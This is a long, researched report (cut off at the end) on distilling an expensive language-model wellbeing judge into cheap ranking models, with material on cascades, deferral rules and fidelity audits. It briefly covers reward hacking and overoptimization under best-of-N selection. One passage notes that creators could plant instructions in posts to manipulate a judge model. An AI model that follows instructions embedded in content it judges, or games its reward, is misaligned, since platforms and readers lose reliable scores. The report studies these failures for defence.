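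Ranking posts by predicted replies also rewarded anger. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledged that the reply predictor was the largest reason people saw ragebait, posts designed to provoke them. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* quotes Bier as saying that X responded by giving the predictor 15 times as much weight on posts from friends. The predictor may have been quite accurate, since angry people do reply, but X should not have rewarded predicted replies so heavily.

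X has since started to target the posts themselves. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 X began using Grok to remove accounts from its creator revenue-sharing programme for soliciting engagement. On November 19, X added labels to its published code for posts that push people to reply, share or click. A Grok-based spam check assigns the labels. In a later release, the code looks them up for the top 200 candidates when building a feed. A post labelled as pushing for replies is supposed to get no credit for its predicted replies, and there are similar rules for shares and clicks. The public code leaves out one final switch, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rules are active.

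The incentive they address is large. In the same code, a predicted reply between two people who follow each other has a weight of 20 and a like has a weight of 0.708, so the reply counts as much as about 28 likes.

These cases show that creators receive coaching on the score and that X considers the resulting posts a problem. They do not measure how many creators changed what they write, and the score predicts behaviour, not wellbeing. A wellbeing term with a small weight would have less effect on a post's reach, so creators would find it harder to notice and have less reason to adapt to it. If a platform gave the term enough weight to change people's feeds, creators would find it easier to notice and have more reason to adapt.

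### Small changes that separate student and judge

The feed uses the student's score, so a creator who edits a post to reach more people gets feedback from that score. The creator has reason to keep an edit that raises it, even if the judge would not rate the post any higher. The risk is therefore greatest where a small edit changes the student's score but not the judge's.

Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, gave this problem a precise definition. Let c_t(x) be the teacher's verdict on an input x, and c_s(x) the student's. An *adversarial disagreement example* is an input for which

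c_t(x) = c_s(x), but c_t(x′) ≠ c_s(x′) for some x′ within a distance ε of x

In the paper's illustration, the teacher and student models both correctly classify a handwritten 3. After a slight change to the image, the teacher still classifies it as a 3, but the student classifies it as an 8. An ordinary fidelity test on the original image would show perfect agreement.

They also defined a stricter standard for a good copy: a student is an (ε, δ)-faithful imitation near x if its confidence stays within δ of the teacher's for every input within ε of x. Searching for the worst nearby input gives a lower limit on δ, and a mathematical approximation of both networks gives a guaranteed upper limit. They trained students to keep the difference in confidence small, and on three datasets of small images those students stayed verifiably closer to their teachers.

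That guarantee is hard to extend to posts. Researchers can measure a change to an image pixel by pixel, but the number of words changed in a sentence doesn't show how much its meaning changed, because one new word can reverse the meaning and a full rewrite can preserve it. A practical test for a feed would use pairs of posts that people consider equivalent and check whether both models treat the posts in each pair alike.

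The same kind of separation appeared on text, where longer or more polished wrong answers misled the small judge JudgeLM much more often than they misled GPT-4. Polish is a surface feature that creators can add to a post.

### Are judges harder to fool?

Larger models seem to depend less on surface features. Gao and colleagues found that the damage term β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied chatbots trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and found that smaller chatbots relied more on simple features such as length.

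Larger models are not always more reliable, however. Nemotron-340B, which has 340 billion parameters, was one of the models that did worse than random at choosing programs in Gui and colleagues' tests. The two reward models that moved Wachi and colleagues' results in opposite directions had 7 and 8 billion parameters, so their training must have mattered more than their size. In Di Bonaventura and colleagues' tests, new wording threw off GPT-4o more often than it did the small Perspective classifier.

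Creators can also try to manipulate a language-model judge by putting instructions in a post, because the judge, unlike a simple classifier, follows written instructions. Developers can train a judge to ignore instructions in posts, but they have to test whether it does.

The judge's main advantage in a distilled system may be that creators get little feedback from it. Their view counts depend on the student, so they find the student's mistakes first. If the platform ranked content with the judge instead, creators would start finding the judge's mistakes.

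### What a platform can do about it

The most direct defence is to have the judge score posts that the feed has served and retrain the student on the results. In the example where one post in 1,000 gets an undeserved 5, a random sample of 1,000 posts contains about one of them. A sample of 1,000 posts that ranked first in their pools contains about 630 and costs no more to judge.

Gao and colleagues calculated what repeated retraining might achieve when developers train a chatbot against a reward model. If they cover the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the final gold score becomes

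R = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

The gain from retraining is β · d · log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. This untested calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. The α term does not change, so retraining would not remove the ordinary winner's curse. Creators also keep adapting between rounds, so a platform that retrains once a year gives them a long time to exploit each version.

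Platforms can also limit how much a single score can move a post. Suppose the ranker treats every student score above 2 as a 2 and chooses at random among the posts that tie for first place. With the faulty posts in the pool, the expected judge score of the top post rises from 0.95 to 1.82. Without them, it falls from 2.59 to 1.90. Whether the cap is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely such a fault is. X's rule for posts that solicit replies is more selective, because it removes the credit for one signal and only on the labelled posts.

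Experiments with chatbots and robots found similarly mixed benefits. Gui and colleagues had a reward model choose from fewer answers whenever a test on separate data suggested trouble. In the six combinations with bad top scores, this raised the share of correct answers by 9 percentage points, compared with always choosing from 32. Over all 65 combinations, the gain was less than one point. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring answers did about as well. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot control, found that this softer selection helped only modestly and that no single setting was best for both safety and success at the task. With the better of Wachi and colleagues' two reward models, a softer rule did worse than taking the top-scoring answer, choosing unsafe answers 8.7% of the time compared with 6.8%.

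The platform could also use an ensemble, which averages the scores of several students. Suppose each student's score is the judge's score plus an error, and its correlation with the judge's score is 0.8, as before. Averaging four students with unrelated errors raises the correlation to 0.94, and the expected judge score of the top post out of 1,000 rises from 2.59 to 3.03. If the four share half of their error variance, the expected score rises only to 2.79. Students distilled from one judge on the same posts will probably share much of their error, especially when they all lack the same facts about the reader. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that ensembles reduced overoptimization in earlier work but did not eliminate it.

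The platform can also use disagreement within the ensemble, for instance by ranking each post on the lowest score any student gives it. This would keep a post from ranking high when only one student overrates it. But it would also push down good posts that are unusual, and small communities could lose reach because the students were trained on fewer of their posts.

Retraining and ensembles both bring the feed closer to the judge's scores, which helps only to the extent that those scores are accurate. As the student's mistakes disappear, a growing share of the remaining overrated posts are ones the judge overrates too, and creators who learn to make such posts will rank well.

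## What is lost when a cheap model decides what the judge sees

A platform can use the judge on only a small share of posts. The fifth premise relies on this to catch most of the cheap model's errors. But in a cascade, the cheap model selects those posts, so the judge can't correct errors on the posts it leaves out.

Cascades come in two forms. In a *ranking funnel*, the cheap model selects the few hundred posts it scores highest, and the judge puts them in order. This mainly loses good posts that the cheap model scored too low. In a *deferral cascade*, the cheap model decides most cases and sends the judge only those where its confidence is low, so the errors are mainly harmful posts that it lets through.

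### Good posts that never reach the judge

Many large recommenders add a lightweight "pre-ranking" step between retrieval and the final ranker. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), from ByteDance's e-commerce team, describes one that cuts thousands of retrieved items to hundreds using only a few facts about each. Language models usually run last. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems*, had a language model rank just 20 candidates at a time because running one on a large set costs too much.

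Suppose a judge that could read all 5,000 candidates for a feed would pick 100 favourites, but the cheap model lets through only 500 posts, including 70 of those favourites. The judge can put those 70 in perfect order, but no later stage can recover the other 30, even with a better judge.

The harm to readers depends on which 30 are missing. If each of the judge's top posts had the same 70% chance of reaching it, a screen of ten posts would draw on roughly the judge's top 14 instead of its top ten. If scores followed a bell curve, the screen would keep about 97% of its advantage over randomly chosen posts. But the missing 30 may have something in common. They may be in Yoruba, for example, or be friends' quiet posts that get few likes. The loss then falls mostly on the readers who would have gained most from those posts.

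The more strongly the cheap model's scores correlate with the judge's, the more of the judge's favourite posts reach the judge. These are the expected numbers if both sets of scores follow a bell curve and the cheap model passes on 500 of 5,000 posts.

| Correlation between the cheap model and the judge | Judge's top 100 that survive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 71 |
| 0.9 | 96 |

The first row describes a platform that selects candidates by predicted engagement, assuming engagement is unrelated to the judge's score. Adding a wellbeing judge after that selection would achieve little, because the selection would already have removed 90 of the 100 candidates the judge would score highest.

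Gu and Sheng (2022), in *On Ranking Consistency of Pre-ranking Stage*, measured how many of the final ranker's top choices passed pre-ranking in the advertising system of a large Chinese shopping platform. They sent copies of live requests to a simulator with no time limit, where the final ranker scored every candidate. Pre-ranking had kept only 64.1% of the ranker's top choices. The pre-ranking model had trained on ads that users had been shown, and its predictions resembled the ranker's on those ads but differed widely on the rest.

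Gu and Sheng's remedy was distillation. They trained the cheap model to copy the ranker's scores for ads that had reached the ranker, whether or not users saw them. The survival rate rose to 79.7% and the click rate rose by 6.7%, with no change in the model's size or inputs. Adding inputs to the old model had helped much less, since its survival rate was already 60.4% with the smallest set of inputs.

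Part of the remaining gap came from mismatched bids rather than from the student. When Gu and Sheng ranked ads by predicted clicks alone, 95.3% of the ranker's top choices survived. The actual system multiplies predicted clicks by the advertiser's bid, and its two stages used different versions of the bid. A wellbeing student could copy its judge well and still lose many of the best posts if the early stage combines its score with cruder estimates of the other ranking factors. Survival therefore has to be measured on the full ranking formula.

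These losses don't show up in ordinary logs. *Rethinking the Role of Pre-ranking in Large-scale E-Commerce Searching System* (2023) explains that customers of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, can buy only items that passed pre-ranking, so the share of purchased items that passed is 100% however bad the model is. Wellbeing surveys miss these losses too, because readers cannot say how they would have felt about posts they never saw.

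Academic tests can hide the losses too. In some of their experiments, Hou and colleagues gave the language model the item a person chose next, mixed with 19 random ones. Wang (2026), in *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking*, calculated how much a ranker's score is inflated by guaranteeing the right item a place on the list. With real retrieval, the top 100 candidates contained the right item for only 2% to 19% of users, across eight datasets of products, films and news. Ranking scores on the three main datasets fell by 92% to 95%. Wang does not claim that commercial systems, which have far more data, retrieve this badly. Gu and Sheng's 64.1% is probably a better guide to those systems, although it counts the items the ranker placed highest, not the ones people chose.

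### Harmful posts that the student is sure about

A deferral cascade needs a rule for what to pass on. Let q be the student's estimate of the chance that a post is harmful. Its confidence is the larger of q and 1 − q, and the simplest rule is

defer if max(q, 1 − q) < t

With the threshold t at 0.9, the judge sees every post that the student scores between 0.1 and 0.9. The average cost per post is

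cost = c_student + p_defer · c_judge

where p_defer is the share of posts passed on. At the earlier invented prices, the judge costs $0.0001 per post and the student a thousandth of that. Deferring 1% of posts then costs $0.0000011 per post, about a ninetieth of the price of judging everything.

Suppose that a million posts include 1,000 harmful ones, and that the student defers 10,000 posts in all.

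| What the student does with the harmful posts | Number | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags them itself | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Passes them to the judge, which catches 90% | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| Confidently treats them as harmless | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 | 350 |

Deferral is useful here because one in 20 of the deferred posts is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 overall. But the judge never sees 300 of the 350 harmful posts that get through, so a perfect judge would catch only 50 more. An engineer who tested the judge on the posts it receives would find that it catches 90% of the harmful ones, although the system as a whole catches 65%.

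Whether the saving is worth it depends on what the platform is scoring. If it scores each of 100 million new posts once a day, the cascade costs $110 a day and the judge alone would cost $10,000. Assuming the judge would also catch 90% of the harmful posts that the student confidently passes, judging everything would catch 25,000 more harmful posts a day, at an extra cost of about 40 cents each. A rich platform should probably pay that. Cascades make more sense for video, where each judgment costs more, and for scores that depend on the reader, where judging every pair of post and reader would cost $50 million a day.

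### When confidence is a good guide

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out the best possible rule for a cascade of two classifiers. It defers item x when

P(judge is right | x) − P(student is right | x) > c

where c is the price of consulting the judge, expressed as a gain in accuracy. A confidence threshold estimates only the student's chance of being right. That is enough if the judge is equally reliable on every item, or if the items the student finds hardest are also the ones where the judge helps most.

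Sending the judge the items the student is least confident about gains little if the judge struggles with the same items. Suppose the student is right about 55% of sarcastic posts and the judge about 58%, while on posts about fasting the student is right about 80% and the judge about 97%. A rule based on the student's confidence would send the sarcastic posts first, raising accuracy on them by 3 points, even though sending the fasting posts would raise accuracy on those by 17.

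Jitkrittum and colleagues deliberately produced such failures with images. In one experiment, the larger model had trained on every available picture of dogs but few of anything else. The confidence rule kept sending it other pictures, which it handled badly. In a second experiment, the rule wasted deferrals on categories with random labels, where neither model could do well. In a third, some categories had 50 training images and others had 500, and the larger model handled the rare ones better.

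The alternative was a very small network, trained on separate data to predict from the student's output how much the judge would help. It beat the confidence rule in all three settings. In the third, it learned to defer items from the rare categories to the judge, which is encouraging for rare harms. But it could overfit, even with two hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units, and there are few examples of rare harms to train it on.

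Such a rule also has to learn from cases where somebody knows which model was right. If a platform treats the judge's scores as the truth, the judge is always right by definition. Only the student's chance of being right then varies, so deferring to the judge when the student is likely to be wrong looks like the best possible rule. The platform would need readers' own reports to find the posts on which the judge does not improve on the student.

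Sending only low-confidence cases to the judge can also miss harm, as with the dieting post from earlier, which harms 2% of its readers. A perfectly calibrated student that can't identify those readers gives the post a 98% chance of being fine for each reader. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, it never sends the post to the judge, even if the judge could see the reader's history. Better calibration can't fix this, because the student's confidence is already correct.

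Weighing mistakes by how much harm they do can help. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, recommends deferring by the expected cost of acting without a check:

risk = min(C_miss · p, C_false · (1 − p))

Here p is a calibrated probability of harm, C_miss is the penalty for leaving a harmful post up, and C_false is the penalty for removing a harmless one. Yadav's main example sets these penalties at 5 and 1, and the cost of a human check at 0.5. Checking is then worthwhile for any post with a 10% to 50% chance of being harmful. If C_miss were 50, the lower limit would fall to 1%, and the dieting post would qualify, along with every other post with a 2% chance of harm. That could make judging many times more expensive.

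Yadav also tested whether the confidence of a commercial model that costs $0.000025 per comment could identify comments on which raters disagreed. On 142,658 comments that several people had rated, it could not. The model gave one sarcastic comment a 96% chance of being toxic, though only 30% of raters had called it toxic. Asking the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, and measuring how undecided its answers were worked much better. This method scored 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while plain confidence scored 0.46.

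When the goal was to avoid serious mistakes, the order reversed. Plain confidence helped, while the six questions did no better than deferring at random. Confidence succeeded partly by luck. The model overestimated toxicity so much that when it gave a 50% chance, only about 24% of raters agreed the comment was toxic, which happened to be near the 17% at which removing a comment becomes worthwhile. A platform therefore has to decide whether to send the judge contested posts or posts where a mistake would be serious. The advantage of the six questions also disappeared on hate-speech data from another platform.

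Results for small language models vary just as much. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) had small models score educational assessments and state their confidence. A cascade of two Claude models cut costs by 76%, with a confidence threshold chosen to keep kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. But *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that the models' word probabilities were equally concentrated for right and wrong answers, so no threshold could separate the two. Nobody has published such a test for wellbeing scores.

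A small model can make many errors when it is highly confident, even if its confidence is informative. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a 147-million-parameter safety classifier with an 8-billion-parameter model, which handles requests when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. Raising that threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 increased the share of chatbot requests sent to the large model from 43% to 62% and raised F1 from 77.4 to 81.1, although the classifier had been at least 95% confident about all the additional requests.

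### What working moderation systems report

TikTok's cascade combines features of both forms. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a low-compute router that compares each new video with a bank of known violations. The router drops the 97.5% of videos that look least like those violations, and a language model that can read images judges the rest. The system uses 1.5% of the compute needed to run the large model on every video.

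In a live test on 12 kinds of violation, the system acted on an average of 41% more videos than the older classifiers did, and the share of those actions that were correct rose by 19%. These gains show that the large model works well on the videos it receives, but they don't show how much harmful video the router drops, because all 50,000 test videos came from the router's output. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router may cause the system to miss violations.

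That risk could be large even if the router is rarely wrong. Suppose a platform receives 100 million videos a day and the router drops 97.5% of them. If one in 10,000 of the dropped videos is harmful, 9,750 harmful videos go unjudged every day.

Pinterest does check what its system lets through. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model that handles items simpler models could not settle. It either passes an item as acceptable or sends it to a human reviewer, so people are the expensive judge here. The model passes 42% of these items without review, up from 20% under the previous system, and operating costs fell by 16%. Reviewers also check a sample of the passed items, from which the team estimates that 13.18% of the low-quality items get through, slightly fewer than before.

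The miss rate of about one in eight is useful, and few companies publish such a figure. But it covers only the difficult items, so anything the simpler models had already let through does not count as a miss. The figure is also for content quality, and a platform might accept that miss rate for dull images but not for posts that encourage self-harm.

### A cascade or a better student for the same money?

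Deferring 1% of posts makes the cascade 11 times as expensive as the student alone. For the same money, the platform could run a larger student on every post. In the example of 1,000 harmful posts, the larger student would be the better purchase only if it caught more than 650 of them without raising more false alarms. Its one advantage is that it might recognise some of the 300 that the small student confidently passed.

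*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) gives some support to cascades. Bouchard tested eight language models on five sets of questions and compared the best pair at each budget with the best single model. On average, the pairs' accuracy was 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points higher. Allowing more than two models didn't help in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points. A likely reason is that confidence partly reflects how hard a question is for every model, so a longer cascade keeps passing questions to models that also get them wrong.

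But none of the single models in that comparison had learned the task from the expensive model. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) made a fairer comparison by putting examples of the expensive "teacher" model's work into the cheaper "student" model's prompt. On simulated household tasks, the student succeeded 87% of the time, against the teacher's 89%, at 43% of the cost, and it beat a plain cascade that cost about the same. On the harder tasks in a second test, even a student with both the examples and a cascade did much worse than the teacher.

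The two methods also work together. In Pinterest's offline tests, the best version without distillation passed 38.9% of items and missed 9.8% of the low-quality ones. A version trained on a larger model's labels and reasons passed 46.9% and missed 8.7%. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) stores the strong model's strategies from deferred questions so that the weak model can reuse them on similar ones.

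For a wellbeing feed, it probably makes sense to distil first and then use a cascade for the posts that the improved student still scores with low confidence. No published study compares the two methods at equal cost on rare harms, where the choice matters most. The benchmarks above measure average success, and a cascade could do better on that while missing the same 300 posts.

### Getting more of the right posts to the judge

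A platform can set a separate threshold for each type of harm. With the penalties for a false removal and a check unchanged, Yadav's formula justifies sending posts to the judge starting at a 1% chance of harm if the penalty for a miss is 50. If that penalty is only 1, as it might be for mild clickbait, no post is worth checking. Using one threshold for both would either send the judge too much clickbait or let dangerous posts through.

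*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a cascade that began with its most accurate model and passed uncertain items to others. The best share of items to pass on varied by type of error. For three types, accuracy was highest when the first model passed on 20% to 30% of items. For another type, passing on any items lowered accuracy.

Setting a separate threshold for each harm requires a separate score for that harm and enough known examples to test the threshold. If a platform has 20 examples of some harm and all 20 reach the judge, the true share that fails to reach it could still be as high as 14%. A guarantee about the whole system does not replace these tests. For example, *CascadeFilter* (2026) chooses its thresholds jointly to meet a quality target, but its guarantee does not cover recall or performance on rare classes.

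Uncertainty also has different causes, and the judge can help with only some of them. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a small model to decide when content moderation needs a person, and to distinguish missing evidence, such as an absent transcript, from gaps in the policy. A judge with access to the reader's history could help with missing evidence, but if the instructions don't cover a case, someone has to rewrite them.

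Another remedy is to send the judge a random share of the posts that the student was sure about. In the example, 1% of them is about 9,900 posts, which nearly doubles the cost of judging and contains about three of the 300 missed harms. This is a poor way to catch individual harmful posts, but it can reveal a kind of harm nobody was looking for, which engineers can then search for. It also lets auditors estimate what the cascade misses.

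Random checks also help when engineers retrain the student. A cascade produces labels mainly for the posts the student passes on, so the new training data include few of the posts it should have passed on but didn't. Gao and colleagues at Pinterest simulated monthly retraining on such data. When the model passed half of all items, it missed an average of 21.7% of the low-quality ones without retraining, 17.7% after retraining on a random sample of past cases, and 13.3% after retraining on a controlled mix of typical, uncertain and recent ones. In a test on the final month, the model missed 71.9% after retraining that concentrated on its known errors, compared with 15.6% after random retraining.

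Finally, engineers can train the first stage to let the right posts through rather than to score every post accurately. The simplest version is to let more posts through. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.7, passing 1,000 posts instead of 500 raises the number of favourites that reach the judge from 71 to 87, but the judge must score twice as many posts. *Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network* (2025) trains all the stages together to maximise the share of target items that pass every stage. OneTrans-V2 combines the stages into one model, in which the final ranker continually trains the pre-ranker. ByteDance reports a 9.74% rise in sales value from the full redesign, though that figure does not isolate the effect of this training.

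For a wellbeing feed, this means using the distilled score in retrieval and pre-ranking as well as in the final ranking. A platform could also reserve some of the 500 places for posts that score well on wellbeing but poorly on predicted engagement.

The judge can also help find candidates. In *Guiding Retrieval using LLM-based Listwise Rankers* (2025), a language model ranks a first batch of search results, and the system uses that feedback to fetch documents the original search missed. This adds little computation to ordinary reranking. TikTok's router applies a similar idea to harmful videos, and moderators can extend it quickly by adding examples to the bank. But a video that resembles none of the known violations will still be among the 97.5% that never reach the large model.

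## How fidelity can be audited

To learn what a student gets wrong, a platform has to show the judge some posts that it would normally leave to the student. Doing this for every post would defeat the purpose of having a student, so an audit uses a sample. The errors an audit can find depend mostly on how the platform draws that sample.

### Drawing the sample

The audit should sample impressions rather than posts. On most platforms a few posts get a large share of the views and many get almost none, so a sample of posts would consist mostly of posts that hardly anyone saw. An impression also records who saw the post, which the judge needs as input if its score depends on the reader.

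A platform could run the audit as follows.

1. Log a day's impressions, with the student's score, the post's position on the screen, and the facts about the reader that the judge would use.
2. Give each impression i a known chance of selection, πᵢ. Set it higher where harm is likely, for example for posts that a safety classifier rates as risky, but never set it to zero.
3. Have the current judge score every sampled impression. Have people score some of them too, without seeing either model's answer.
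4. Record the error yᵢ for each impression. In the simplest version, yᵢ is 1 if the student passed a post that the judge calls harmful, and 0 otherwise.
5. Weight the errors back to the whole day:

error rate = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

Here N is the number of impressions that day, and the sum runs over the sample. An impression with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times because it represents ten similar impressions.

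In an invented example, a small platform has a million impressions in a day, and a safety classifier rates 10,000 of them as risky. Auditors sample 1,000 of the risky impressions and 1,000 of the rest.

| | Impressions | Sampled | πᵢ | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated risky | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 50 | 500 |
| All others | 990,000 | 1,000 | 0.00101 | 1 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | | 51 | 1,490 |

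The estimated error rate is 0.149%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 51 out of 2,000, or 2.55%, which is about 17 times too high. An ordinary random sample of 2,000 would have contained about three misses, too few to learn much from.

But one miss among the ordinary impressions accounts for two-thirds of the estimated total. Finding one miss in a sample of 1,000 is consistent with about 25 to 5,500 misses in that group. Oversampling gives the platform good information about the harms that the classifier recognises but little new information about the others.

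An impression sample also contains only posts the feed showed. To find good posts that the student scored too low, the platform needs a separate sample of the candidates it rejected at retrieval or ranking.

### What it costs to rule out a rare miss

Suppose auditors check n random impressions and find no misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate of about 3/n. Bounding the rate at 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 checks with no misses.

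At the hypothetical price of $0.0001 per judgment, the judge can do 30,000 checks for $3. If human checks cost 50 cents each, the same audit costs $15,000, so the cost of human checks limits what a platform can establish.

The rule also applies only if the auditors find no misses, which is unlikely unless the true rate is well below the bound. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, then 30,000 checks will turn up at least one miss 78% of the time. With one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the auditors need 47,000 checks to make the same claim. They need that many checks for each group of readers they want to make the claim about.

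A bound of 1 in 10,000 may still be too weak. If the large platform in the earlier example shows ten posts for each of its 1 billion daily feed requests, it could pass this audit and miss up to a million harmful impressions a day.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) gives the best public account of such sampling. It describes a system that Pinterest has run every day for over a year to measure what share of impressions went to content that breaks a given policy. A fidelity audit has to solve the same sampling problem, although it compares a student with a judge instead of measuring prevalence.

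The system gives each post j the weight

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν · (sⱼ^γ + ε)

and draws posts with probability proportional to it. Cⱼ is the number of impressions the post received that day, and sⱼ is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε keeps posts with very low scores in the draw, and a post without a score gets a stand-in value such as the day's median. To estimate prevalence, the system divides each sampled post's impressions by its selection probability, as in the weighted formula above.

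This raised the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by impressions alone. Because of the reweighting, a stale risk model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In a simulation, a badly degraded risk score widened the 95% interval by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth.

Emphasizing risk too heavily makes the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised γ to 4 in the simulation, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1. A few posts with tiny selection probabilities had such large weights that they dominated the result, like the single ordinary miss in the example above.

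A language model labels the sampled posts based on their images and text, following a policy prompt of about 3,000 tokens. Before launching a metric, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority label from three human reviewers. After launch, people check a random subset of the daily sample, and the team regularly retests the model on posts labelled by experts. The model costs about 95% less per label than human review. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% in a policy area's prevalence.

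Even a small false-alarm rate can ruin the measurement. If θ is the true prevalence, r is the share of violations that the model catches and f is the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags, then

measured prevalence = r · θ + f · (1 − θ)

With θ at 0.1%, r at 90% and f at 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the truth, and about half of the apparent violations are false alarms. Missing a tenth of the violations matters far less. If the team knows r and f, it can undo the error with

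θ = (measured prevalence − f)/(r − f)

Pinterest does this only when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence or the model's bias approaches the smallest change it wants to detect. At a prevalence of 0.1%, ruling out the first condition means showing that f is below 0.01%. By the 3/n rule, people would have to review 30,000 harmless posts without finding a false alarm. A fidelity audit has the same difficulty, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless post in 1,000 will make the student appear to have missed hundreds of harms that do not exist.

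Pinterest labels each post without considering who sees it. This works for a content policy, because a post breaks the rules whoever the viewer is, but not for the dieting post, whose effect depends on the reader. Auditing judgments of that effect requires sampling pairs of readers and posts, so the people checking the judge would have to read strangers' histories. The platform could instead recruit volunteers to rate posts in their own feeds, but volunteers may differ from other users.

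### When the feed uses the score it is being tested on

Pinterest has also measured how well a model that is cheap to run can stand in for an expensive language model. In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sort posts into buckets by the cheap model's score. They use the language model's daily labels to estimate what share of each bucket belongs to a category, such as AI-generated images. They can then estimate the category's prevalence in any experiment by counting the impressions in each bucket, with no new labels.

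In about 300 audits, the ranking method's 95% interval contained the language model's estimate 92% of the time. This is close to the rate expected of a well-calibrated method, because the language model's estimate has sampling error too.

In one experiment, however, the treatment removed posts with high scores from the same cheap model. The cheap method estimated that prevalence fell by 1.03 percentage points, while the language model estimated 0.70. For a second category, the estimates were 0.49 and 0.31. Some of the difference could be chance, but it could also plausibly come from the posts that replaced the removed ones. These may include more of the same material in a form that the cheap model scores too low, so a bucket would no longer contain the mixture that the team had measured. A wellbeing student is always in this position because the feed ranks by its score. An audit on traffic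 that the student did not rank could therefore overstate its fidelity.

### How Netflix maintains a judge

The judge needs regular checks too. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix checks the judge it uses for short messages that explain a recommendation, such as a comparison with a film the member has already watched. A language model writes the messages, and the judge decides whether each one is fit to show.

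Netflix's writing experts first defined three conditions that every message must meet. They built a test set of about 900 messages with human verdicts. A little over half were failures, each with a written reason. Netflix then tuned the judge's instructions on these examples, counting it as an error if the judge rejected a bad message for the wrong reason. On one of the three conditions, tuning on verdicts alone did not improve the judge, but tuning on verdicts and reasons did. A student that outputs only a number cannot be checked this way because it gives no reasons.

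In use, the judge returns each failed message to the writer model with the reason it failed, up to three times. The system then drops any message that still fails. Over 75% of messages eventually passed.

Each week at least three people rate about 300 messages. The sample covers messages that passed at once, messages that passed after revision and messages that the system dropped, with extra weight on new titles. Including the dropped ones matters, since a sample of what members saw would never reveal a good message that the judge had rejected. For each measure M, such as the share of bad messages caught, Netflix requires

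M(judge) ≥ mean of M(raters) − 2 × standard deviation of M(raters)

where both the judge and the individual raters are scored against the raters' majority verdict. If the judge falls below this line, Netflix tunes it again, and a person reviews the new instructions before they go live.

This allows for weeks when the material is hard for everyone, but it can be very lenient. If three raters match the majority on 95%, 85% and 75% of messages, their standard deviation is 10 points and the judge passes with 65%. A week's sample is also small. Even if the judge were right about all of 100 sampled dropped messages, it could still be wrong on 3% of dropped messages overall.

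The judge never fell below the threshold during a five-week experiment, so nobody yet knows how well the retuning works. The weekly reviews still found problems, such as messages that met all three conditions but were confusing, and comparisons between stand-up comedians from very different cultural settings. Problems like these barely affect the agreement figures, because the judge and the raters follow the same flawed instructions.

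Kong and colleagues regard agreement with raters as necessary but not sufficient, so they ran the experiment on tens of millions of members. Those who saw the messages watched 0.2% more content that was new to them, and 0.3% more of their sessions led to them playing something. These results show that the messages affected viewing, but not that anyone was better off.

### Correcting many cheap labels with a few good ones

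Suppose a platform wants to know what share of impressions people would call harmful. Human labels for 1,000 impressions give an imprecise answer. The judge's labels for 100,000 impressions give a precise one that may be wrong. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to combine them, which takes the judge's average from the large sample and corrects it by the judge's average error in the small one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate as

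θ̂ = (λ/U) Σ g(W) + (1/L) Σ (Z − λ · g(W))

The first sum covers the U impressions that only the judge labelled, and the second covers the L impressions that both the judge and people labelled. g(W) is the judge's label, Z is the human label, and λ sets how heavily the estimate relies on the judge.

In an invented example with λ = 1, the judge labels 3.0% of the 100,000 impressions harmful. Of the other 1,000, it labels 32 harmful and people label 40 harmful, with 28 in common. The judge's rate on those 1,000 is 0.8 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 3.8%, give or take 0.8 points. The human labels alone would give 4.0%, give or take 1.2 points, and it would take about 2,400 of them to match the narrower margin.

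The estimate stays correct on average however biased the judge is, because the human labels measure the bias. A poor judge only makes the method less useful. With a very large number of judge labels and the best choice of λ, L human labels are worth

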